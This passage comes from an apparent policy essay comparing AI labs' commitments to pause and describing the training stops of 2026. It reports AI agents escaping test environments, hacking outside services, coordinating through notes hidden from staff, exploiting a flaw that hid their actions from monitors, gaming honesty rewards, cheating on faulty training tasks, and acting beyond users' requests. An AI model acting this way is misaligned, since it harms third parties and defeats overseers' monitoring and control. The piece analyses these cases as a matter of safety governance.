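- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty also ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
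- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it must make a significant effort to do so, but it need not delay.

None of this requires a delay in a close race with a careless rival, the situation Anthropic says it fears. Even a clear lead gives limited protection. In the imagined pause, where Anthropic soon used up half of a two-month lead, the duty to delay would have ended once the lead was gone, whether or not anyone had fixed the model.

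A model also counts as highly capable only if it can automate AI research. It qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further. Anthropic's example starts from a ninefold increase in effective compute per year, so doubling the rate of progress means two years of growth in one, an 81-fold increase.

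Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach by settling a doubtful case. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because ninefold is two years' worth of threefold growth. Yet the model does not qualify in this way, since progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and admits that the threshold has proven difficult to define in practice. The result is odd for a trigger for delay, because AI could be doing much of the research that keeps a lab advancing without bringing Appendix A into force.

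Anthropic can do more than the policy requires. After readers raised the point, it clarified in April 2026 that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it sees fit, and it now says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that Appendix A does not cover. The policy allows Amodei to keep his promise to stop but does not require him to.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to build or release next. They need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar dangers anyway. This is a real check, but the 2023 policy would have forbidden such a decision outside an emergency.

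Most of the other 2026 amendments concern evidence. Since April, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose when it redacts a published report, but it can show the full version to as few as 200 employees instead of all regular staff. These changes affect who can examine a decision to continue more than they affect when Anthropic has to stop.

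Anthropic has also set public goals that it does not treat as firm commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways past its weapons filters and compared the results with those of the outsiders it pays for such discoveries. So a company can take a non-binding goal seriously, but if Anthropic had missed this one, the only consequence would have been giving itself a bad grade.

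### The other companies' rules

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored "high" for risk after safeguards, and not to develop a model further if it still scored "critical".

The April 2025 version, which OpenAI rewrote in 2026, covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with a High capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needed them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate. A Safety Advisory Group of employees made recommendations, and the company's leaders made the decisions. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a comparable system without comparable safeguards, but it had to announce the change, conclude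 that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised a more drastic stop, in which it would give up competing with a rival project and help it instead. The details were left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would first have to conclude that the rival was both ahead and safety-conscious, and a company that wants the same customers is unlikely to reach either conclusion quickly.

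Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 was less definite. If a model came close to a dangerous ability before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other measures. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached a dangerous level of ability could go on general release only after an internal body had approved the case for its safety. DeepMind presented the protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies did the same, a position Anthropic took a year later.

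THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports on a September draft of rules for Microsoft's models that ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. The models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such a code would make a model easier to stop, but someone would still have to decide when Microsoft should stop building it. The table therefore compares only the rules that bind companies.

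| Rules | What triggers a stop | What stops | Who decides | What allows a restart | Can rivals' conduct excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 (RSP 1.0) | A model nears the next danger level and the safeguards are missing | Training and release | The company, under a set procedure | The missing safeguards, or proof that the test was too cautious | No, except in an extreme emergency |
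| Anthropic, 2025 (RSP 2.2) | Anthropic cannot rule out a dangerous ability and has no adequate safeguards | Use of the model, and training of equal or stronger ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The required safeguards | Yes, by lowering the requirements |
| Anthropic, 2026 (RSP 3.4) | A highly capable model, plus either a clear lead or rivals that are all careful | Development and release, as needed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong safety argument, protection equal to rivals', or loss of the lead | Yes |
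| OpenAI, 2025 (Preparedness Framework) | A High or Critical capability without adequate safeguards | Release if High; development too if Critical | Company leaders, on advice from staff | Adequate safeguards | Yes, under conditions |
| OpenAI, 2018 (charter) | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | Competition with that rival | OpenAI, by agreement with the rival | None given | A rival's success is the trigger |
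| Google DeepMind, 2025 (Frontier Safety Framework) | A model reaches a critical capability level | General release | An internal governance body | An approved safety case | Yes |

Only the 2023 policy would have held Anthropic to its promise while a rival behaved carelessly. Even some people who want a pause would let rivals end it. Lifland wants labs to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, he would have them resume as slowly as they could without losing. By default, Lifland would stop until it became clear that nobody else would, whereas Anthropic continues unless it is well ahead or its rivals are careful too.

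### Does any rule cover a problem that nobody can fix?

None of these rules provides for a company to stop developing more capable models if it concludes that alignment cannot be solved. The charter comes closest to a permanent stop, but the reason for stopping would be that someone else might succeed.

The 2023 RSP set no time limit on a pause, which implied that training could never resume if the safeguards were never developed. OpenAI's rule for Critical capabilities worked much the same way. But Anthropic clearly expected to develop the safeguards. It called the pause temporary, planned to use the time to build them, and arranged its finances for a delay rather than closure. The most drastic step in its procedures was to delete a model, after which the company could train another.

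Under version 3.4, an unfixable problem might not lead to a lasting halt. If Anthropic could not make its safety argument, it would delay the work under Appendix A only while it was ahead or its rivals were all careful. Otherwise it would publish its assessment of the risk and say whether it thought the benefits justified continuing. If the board and the Trust agreed, it could conclude that they did, and that its rivals made much of the danger unavoidable.

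In 2025, Google DeepMind suggested that automated monitoring of a model's visible reasoning could be a reasonable protection for a time. It openly acknowledged that further protections might be necessary once a model could scheme in ways people could not monitor, and that researchers were still working on them. It did not say what it would do if that research failed.

Anthropic had thought about failure before it wrote any of these rules, but it never turned its pessimistic scenario into a threshold with a test and a consequence. A short clause could do this, for example by requiring the company to end its work on more capable models if a pause lasted a year and the missing safeguard was still not in sight, unless outside reviewers found good reason to expect a solution.

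A company in that position would be under great pressure to amend the clause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, while the Trust only has to be consulted. A law would be harder to change, and in November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would include audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic gave up its duty to pause partly because they would have been free to continue.

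## What labs have done when their systems failed

Anthropic removed its general duty to pause in February 2026, but it halted parts of its work several times later that year. OpenAI, which still had a duty to halt development of a model with a Critical capability, stopped some of its training twice. These stops are better evidence of what a lab does when a system fails than its written rules are, because the company had to give something up.

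### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment while the company was measuring how well they could exploit security flaws. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety group OpenAI brought in afterwards, concluded that the agents were trying to get a high score, without any longer-term plan.

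OpenAI had protected the models its customers used better than the ones it was testing. Based on tests it ran after the attack, it believes the safeguards on its products would have prevented it. But it had focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

Weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

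Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and after 7 August it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

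OpenAI continued smaller training runs and other research, and customers could still use its products. The company said in a newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

On 18 August OpenAI said that before it began the largest run, it would use smaller runs to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. Ten days later it restarted the largest run, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place, but at the beginning of September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

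OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence the company had by then. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a model would try to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused to let it take an action, and Astra never did. In another, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July attack and placed tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra did so in none.

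These are good results, but they show only that OpenAI's methods had worked on the present version of Astra, and the restarted run was for future versions. In later simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attempted attacks more often than Sol, the reverse of OpenAI's ranking. Astra's suspicion that the results were fake may excuse its attempts, but OpenAI's tests were also simulations. A lab that restarts a run because of its own scenarios is relying on them to resemble other people's, and OpenAI's did not resemble the Institute's.

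OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time and the delay.

OpenAI also introduced a narrower rule for pausing individual runs. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as the stopping stance requires, but the rule doesn't cover the decision to build the next model.

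### From "Critical" to on sale in four weeks

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because that test might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another from 20 recent, serious flaws. Astra did far better on it than Sol. Experts also watched Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system.

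Two days later the company began releasing it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first, to give them time to repair their weaknesses. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested on several layers of protection. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it refused 91.5% of test prompts designed to defeat that training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitors to catch the rest. It accepted that these safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

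Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, its published description of the model and its tests. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh the results against the remaining failures and the signs that the model recognised tests. This comes close to admitting that OpenAI could not demonstrate the model's alignment. Someone who holds the stopping stance would see that as a reason not to release the model, but OpenAI treated it as a caveat in the documentation.

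### The second pause

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models gained limited internet access that it should not have had. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it had contained the incident.

The public first heard about the pause in connection with other incidents. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, places the decision a few hours after another disclosure on Friday 25 September. OpenAI had said it was reviewing summer incidents in which agents searching government websites had gone beyond what their users asked. Readers that weekend would naturally have assumed that these incidents led to the pause.

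OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days if it began on the day of the incident, or six if it began on the Friday. The rest of the business continued during the pause, including the annual developer conference on 29 September.

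Outsiders learned of the restart only on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It describes moving training and testing to offline environments and using OpenAI's strongest models to attack the boundaries. During this exercise, the agents found a serious flaw in a widely used data compression tool, which its maintainers then fixed.

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

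The second pause casts doubt on OpenAI's decision to restart after the first. OpenAI declared its new requirements in place on 28 August, and 23 days later a model reached the internet anyway. An engineer would point out that the second failure was smaller. The agents in July had cooperated unnoticed for months and attacked other companies, while in September OpenAI noticed the problem and stopped training within the week. OpenAI had become better at detecting failures, but installing a list of safeguards, its condition for restarting in August, did not ensure that models would stay where it put them. The company seems to agree, since it now expects to "hit pause" again as other problems appear.

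### Anthropic's smaller stops

Anthropic made several less conspicuous stops in the first half of 2026. In February, its staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks that had caused them.

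In April, Anthropic held a finished model back from general sale because it was skilled at finding software flaws. The company kept using the model internally and limited outside access. By August, selected partners were using the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, without the usual safeguards against hacking, while ordinary customers had models with those safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic thus gave up sales of its strongest model to most customers.

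A model on restricted release can still misbehave when a trusted tester uses it. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute was using it. Restricted releases are meant for organisations of this kind.

Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. It had been producing tasks faster than it could check them, and models were learning to cheat on the faulty ones. The freeze lasted about a month, and in that time the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated each one only after repairing it. The transfer of product engineers to security was part of a wider effort that began the same month. Product teams stopped building most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to normal work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

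Of anything in these cases, those criteria come closest to a condition that a lab set before it knew how the work would go. But Anthropic admits that the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, which is where the summer's incidents happened.

Anthropic began searching its records for such incidents on 23 July. The same day, it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It then paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. To restart this training, it moved the most dangerous tests into stronger isolation and built a monitor that detects attempts to escape a test. By the end of August most of the training was running again, but some parts were still on hold pending human review or a better version of the monitor.

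Anthropic also tried to find out why its models had misbehaved. It deliberately trained a model roughly the size of its Opus series on 80 faulty tasks that earlier checks had caught. In simulations, this model would break out of its environment and attack other people's systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly. So faulty training tasks can produce this kind of misalignment, and better tasks should reduce it, though Anthropic does not think faulty tasks were the only cause. Experiments like this are the best argument for responding to a failure by pausing and fixing it, because a lab that can produce a fault on purpose has some idea of how to remove it.

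Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He objected that they were "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and wanted slower progress that people could predict and verify. A commentator known as Roon, who many believe works at OpenAI, also welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

### Anthropic's delay of November

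Anthropic says it did so three months later. The announcement of 30 November names no incident as the cause. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. It also stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Customers keep the models they already have, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and research continues.

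Anthropic has announced a delay of at least six weeks for its latest frontier model, which Amodei could extend "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic will judge its own progress and has not announced what would satisfy it.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.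 One morning's trading cannot show how investors would react to a longer stop, but it suggests that they did not expect this one to do the company much harm.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had paused at all. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a false claim. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers, which would be a lot of trouble to go to for a pretence. The transfer is the best reason to take the delay seriously, though the embedded evaluators who have begun work at the company are the outsiders best placed to confirm the delay.

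Using a model, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. That is about 6% of the six weeks, because the delay affects only one stage of training.

This estimate measures how much the delay slows the field, and six weeks without pretraining slows it hardly at all. But Anthropic wanted the time to make its models harder to steal and better aligned. If the next run starts with much better security, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

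Anthropic's other new measure, which it calls an experiment, may do more. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

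Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 37 days is only about a tenth of a year. Olle Häggström, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, was nearly speechless at the size of the offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the labs to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is proposing to slow down to 85. Häggström's estimate assumes six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay them by at most 84 days in total.

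### Taking back a product

Labs sometimes discover a fault after releasing a model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users excessively, praising bad ideas and encouraging questionable decisions. Users complained within days, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI traced the flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off. But the update did well on the standard tests, people in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have blocked it. Once OpenAI knew the cause, it could correct the training and add such a test.

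A recall like this differs from a halt in training in who discovers the fault and what the company gives up. The public found this fault after being exposed to it. OpenAI had a working predecessor ready, so customers lost very little and the company did not have to stop any training. A lab that halts training loses time in the race to build its next model, though its customers may notice nothing. Anthropic's decision to discard three days of training falls between the two, because the company returned to an earlier version before anyone outside had encountered the faulty one.

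OpenAI argued in July 2026 that tests before release need to be combined with limited use and the ability to "intervene, pause, or roll back". Rolling back a model works when the problem is flattery, but it works less well when an agent has already attacked another company, because restoring the old model does not undo the attack. A company also cannot recall a model that others have downloaded and run on their own computers.

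Governments can order a recall too. The commentator Michael Parekh writes that in June 2026 the United States government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). If that is right, the government kept products off the market for longer than either lab paused training of its most capable models that summer and autumn, counting only pauses with a published length.

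### Every stop was for a repair

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Stop | Trigger | What halted | Length | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery that users noticed | One version of a product | Until a corrected model was ready | Better training and a new test |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at finding software flaws | General sale | Successor still restricted in August | Safeguards against misuse |
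| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face, then Astra's abilities | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest run | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | New security and monitoring |
| Anthropic, July–August 2026 | Unauthorised access during tests | Cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks, longer for some parts | New monitoring and isolation |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | Training of the most capable models | 6 to 11 days | Confidence in extra safeguards |
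| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident; a higher standard | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for pretraining | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

No company in these cases said that it had met a problem it could not solve. Each time, the company named something to repair or improve, and where work has resumed, it did so after the repair was in place, without the company first having to show that the resulting system was safe. The company itself decided when to resume, and outsiders at most advised it.

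The cases show that labs do sometimes stop. OpenAI held back its largest planned run during a close race, and Anthropic delayed a model even though no incident had forced it to and its own policy probably did not require it. Both companies reacted faster as the year went on. But neither ever stopped all its work on more capable models, and the training pauses that have ended lasted weeks at most.

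It is hard to generalise from a handful of stops at two companies in less than two years. Most of the details also come from the companies themselves, which have much more reason to publicise a pause than to reveal that staff asked for one and managers refused. Anthropic's latest delay has not ended yet. If the company extends it in January because alignment has not improved enough, that would be the first public case of a lab continuing to wait for a fix that was late.

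The larger difficulty is that the responses of OpenAI and Anthropic don't show whether either lab would shut down a system over an insoluble problem, because the faults of 2026 were all problems engineers know how to work on. They included gaps in monitoring, weak isolation and badly made training tasks.

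## What competition does to a lab's willingness to stop

A lab that could not solve a safety problem might keep building because its rivals would. Its leaders could think the whole industry should stop but also that if their company stopped alone, a more careless one would take the lead and the danger would grow. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it removed its general duty to pause.

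### The race as an inequality

Imagine two labs, one careful and one careless. The careful lab wants to know whether the total risk of catastrophe is lower if it stays in the race or if it stops. It needs to estimate the following:

- *q* is the chance that the careful lab leads at the dangerous moment, if it stays.
- *D* is the extra risk if the careless lab leads instead.
- *a* is the risk that the careful lab adds by racing, for example because its rivals hurry to keep up.
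- *b* is the risk that it would remove by stopping, if that moved rivals or governments to slow down.

Let *R* be the risk if the careful lab leads and its racing doesn't make other labs hurry. Let *D* be the extra risk if the careless lab leads instead, and *a* the risk that the careful lab's racing adds by making others hurry. If the careful lab stays in the race, it leads with probability *q*, so the total risk is *R* + (1 − *q*)*D* + *a*. If it stops, the careless lab leads for certain, but stopping lowers the risk by *b*, so the total is *R* + *D* − *b*. Staying is therefore safer only if *qD* is greater than *a* + *b*.

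If *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 20 percentage points, *qD* is 10 points, so the lab should stay if *a* and *b* add up to less than 10 points. The table sets *R* at 20% and varies the rest. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | *q* | *D* | *a* | *b* | Risk if it stays | Risk if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab is much safer than its rival | 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 33% | 38% |
| Its racing makes others hurry | 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 38% | 36% |
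| It is only slightly safer than its rival | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 25.5% | 23% |
| It will probably not lead anyway | 0.2 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 39% | 38% |

Many disputes about stopping concern one of these terms. Decker relies on *D*. He argues that companies can afford costly safety measures only if they have a lead and some market power, and that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Cheating rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tests, so labs do seem to differ in how carefully they train their models. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the best scores, also made the models that attacked outsiders in the summer of 2026. A low rate of cheating on small tasks is weak evidence of how a company would handle a superintelligence.

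Critics of Anthropic often think *a* is large. In November, when the company was about to sell shares to the public, Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, accused it of developing AI recklessly and causing others to do the same. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Raemon's impression is that OpenAI would be less committed to RSI if Anthropic were less committed to it. Nobody outside the two companies can easily check this.

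The forum post's argument that one frontier lab should close depends on *b*, because it relies on the closure alarming politicians. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put *b* near zero for any single company, because they think another developer would destroy the world instead.

Nobody can measure these quantities well, and a lab that wants to stay has a financial reason to overestimate *q* and *D* and to underestimate *a* and *b*.

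Suppose a lab has given up on finding a fix, and its leaders believe a superintelligence would end in catastrophe 95% of the time if they built it and 97% of the time if their rival did. *D* is then 2 points and *qD* is 1, so by the inequality the lab should stop if *a* and *b* add up to more than 1 point. Competition is a good reason to keep building only if a lab believes its own care makes a large difference. If Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, it would lose most of this reason.

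### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* started a long argument in November 2026 about "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz quotes the post's definition, in which SURA's supporters hold that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. They also hold that employees who take alignment seriously should quit, including alignment researchers and those who think their company is better than its competitors. In their view, a country that comes to share these worries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, continue. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if everyone else keeps racing.

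Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it will probably not happen, and that much of the world's chance of survival lies in a fallback called Plan C. Vitalik Buterin describes the fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA*:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race now, and widen their lead over the others as far as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
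3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

If this is the most likely way to survive, SURA does harm, because it would take the most safety-minded companies out of the lead and remove the most safety-minded people from the companies. In the inequality, it would lower *q* in exchange for a *b* that Alexander thinks is small. He even thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

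Plan C includes a stop, which the race argument tends to obscure. Having the careful lab in front is safer only if it will use its lead for safety when the time comes. Otherwise, *D* is much smaller and the reason for staying in the race is much weaker. A lab that defends racing on these grounds should therefore be able to explain how it will know when to stop, and so far the labs have not explained this.

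A lab that stopped alone would stop only briefly. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, calls this "burning a lead", and notes that the pause lasts only as long as the lead does. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and both Amodei and Lifland think alignment research could use much more time than that. A joint pause by all the leading labs would last longer, but only if the next labs were more than a few months behind them.

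### The replies to Alexander

On 3 November Irving objected that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea, and that Alexander admits this deep in his post. In Irving's version, one frontier lab announces a capability pause, which stops its frontier training but not the rest of the company's work. The lab defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. If no one else pauses in response, it resumes training.

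The inequality leaves this option out because it compares staying for good with stopping for good. Some invented numbers show how much difference a time limit could make. Suppose *q* is still 0.5 and *D* is still 20 points, ignoring *a*, and that the total risk would be 15 points lower if rivals joined in than if the lab had raced on. If the lab stops for good and nobody follows, the risk is 10 points higher, so it should stop only if it thinks the chance that others will follow is above 40%. If it instead pauses for two months and then resumes, it loses only part of its lead, and *q* might fall from 0.5 to 0.45. A pause that nobody joins then raises the risk by only one point, so pausing is worth trying if the chance that others will follow is above about 6%.

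Rivals may not take a short pause seriously and could use the two months to catch up. A permanent closure would be harder to ignore. Still, Irving's version requires much less confidence in other people, and most of Alexander's argument does not apply to it.

Irving also disputes the idea that a company would find it easier to promise to pause if others do than to pause alone. A conditional promise requires managers to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and how they would respond, and he points out that companies do not usually act on such evidence. His own plan has some of the same problem, because the lab has to decide at the end whether anyone has followed. But by then the lab has already stopped, which gives its rivals something definite to respond to.

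Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and the world should also prepare for a race. But he thinks some people and groups can prepare for the race while others call on the labs to stop, so not everyone has to do both. He expects reasonable calls to stop to help even if the race continues, though he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear. He also thinks that advancing capabilities uses up time, which adds to *a*, and that people who quit the major labs and raise the alarm make a difference, which adds to *b*.

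Buterin's objection is about *D*. He sees no practical difference between Plan C and the openly nationalistic argument that America must build powerful AI first, because supporters of both treat their own side as the good one that must win. Alexander once distinguished weapons that work better for whoever is right, such as logical debate, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin uses this distinction against him, arguing that racing is the second kind because a careless company can race as effectively as a careful one.

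The inequality can lead to a bad outcome when several labs apply it. Suppose two labs each believe that the other winning would add 20 points of risk, and each estimates *a* at 6 and *b* at 2. Both find that 10 is greater than 8, so both stay in the race. Together they add 12 points of risk, though at most one of them can be right that it is the safer lab. If they are equally careful, *D* is zero and those 12 points bring no safety benefit.

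This does not prove that a lab should stop, because some labs are more careful than others. But a lab's opinion of its own care is poor evidence for *D* when its rivals hold the same opinion of themselves. An outside comparison would be better evidence.

In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes part of Alexander's answer to Buterin. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He accepts that these companies may fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that the better side should then surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

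Pace offers other comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. In another, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those at the company already building one.

Alexander's analogies leave out the danger from the careful side's own work. A successful Ukrainian defence would not risk killing everyone, and a country can keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent for decades without firing them, but a lab that stays in the race must build and run the dangerous system. In his story about Mexico, Pace asks what the government should do with the second militia after the cartels have already been stopped, but no lab can assume that its most careless rival has been stopped. If it had been, Alexander would presumably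 want the careful labs to pause too.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Carlsmith argues in his March 2026 essay that the AI race, often treated as a prisoner's dilemma, may be more like a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, so they need trust more than enforcement.

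In Carlsmith's two-country example, humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. Modeling this as a game requires a value for each outcome. The invented values used here are 0 for extinction, 1 for survival in a world led by your country, 0.5 for survival in a world led by your rival, and 0.75 for survival when neither country rushes. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first.

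| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

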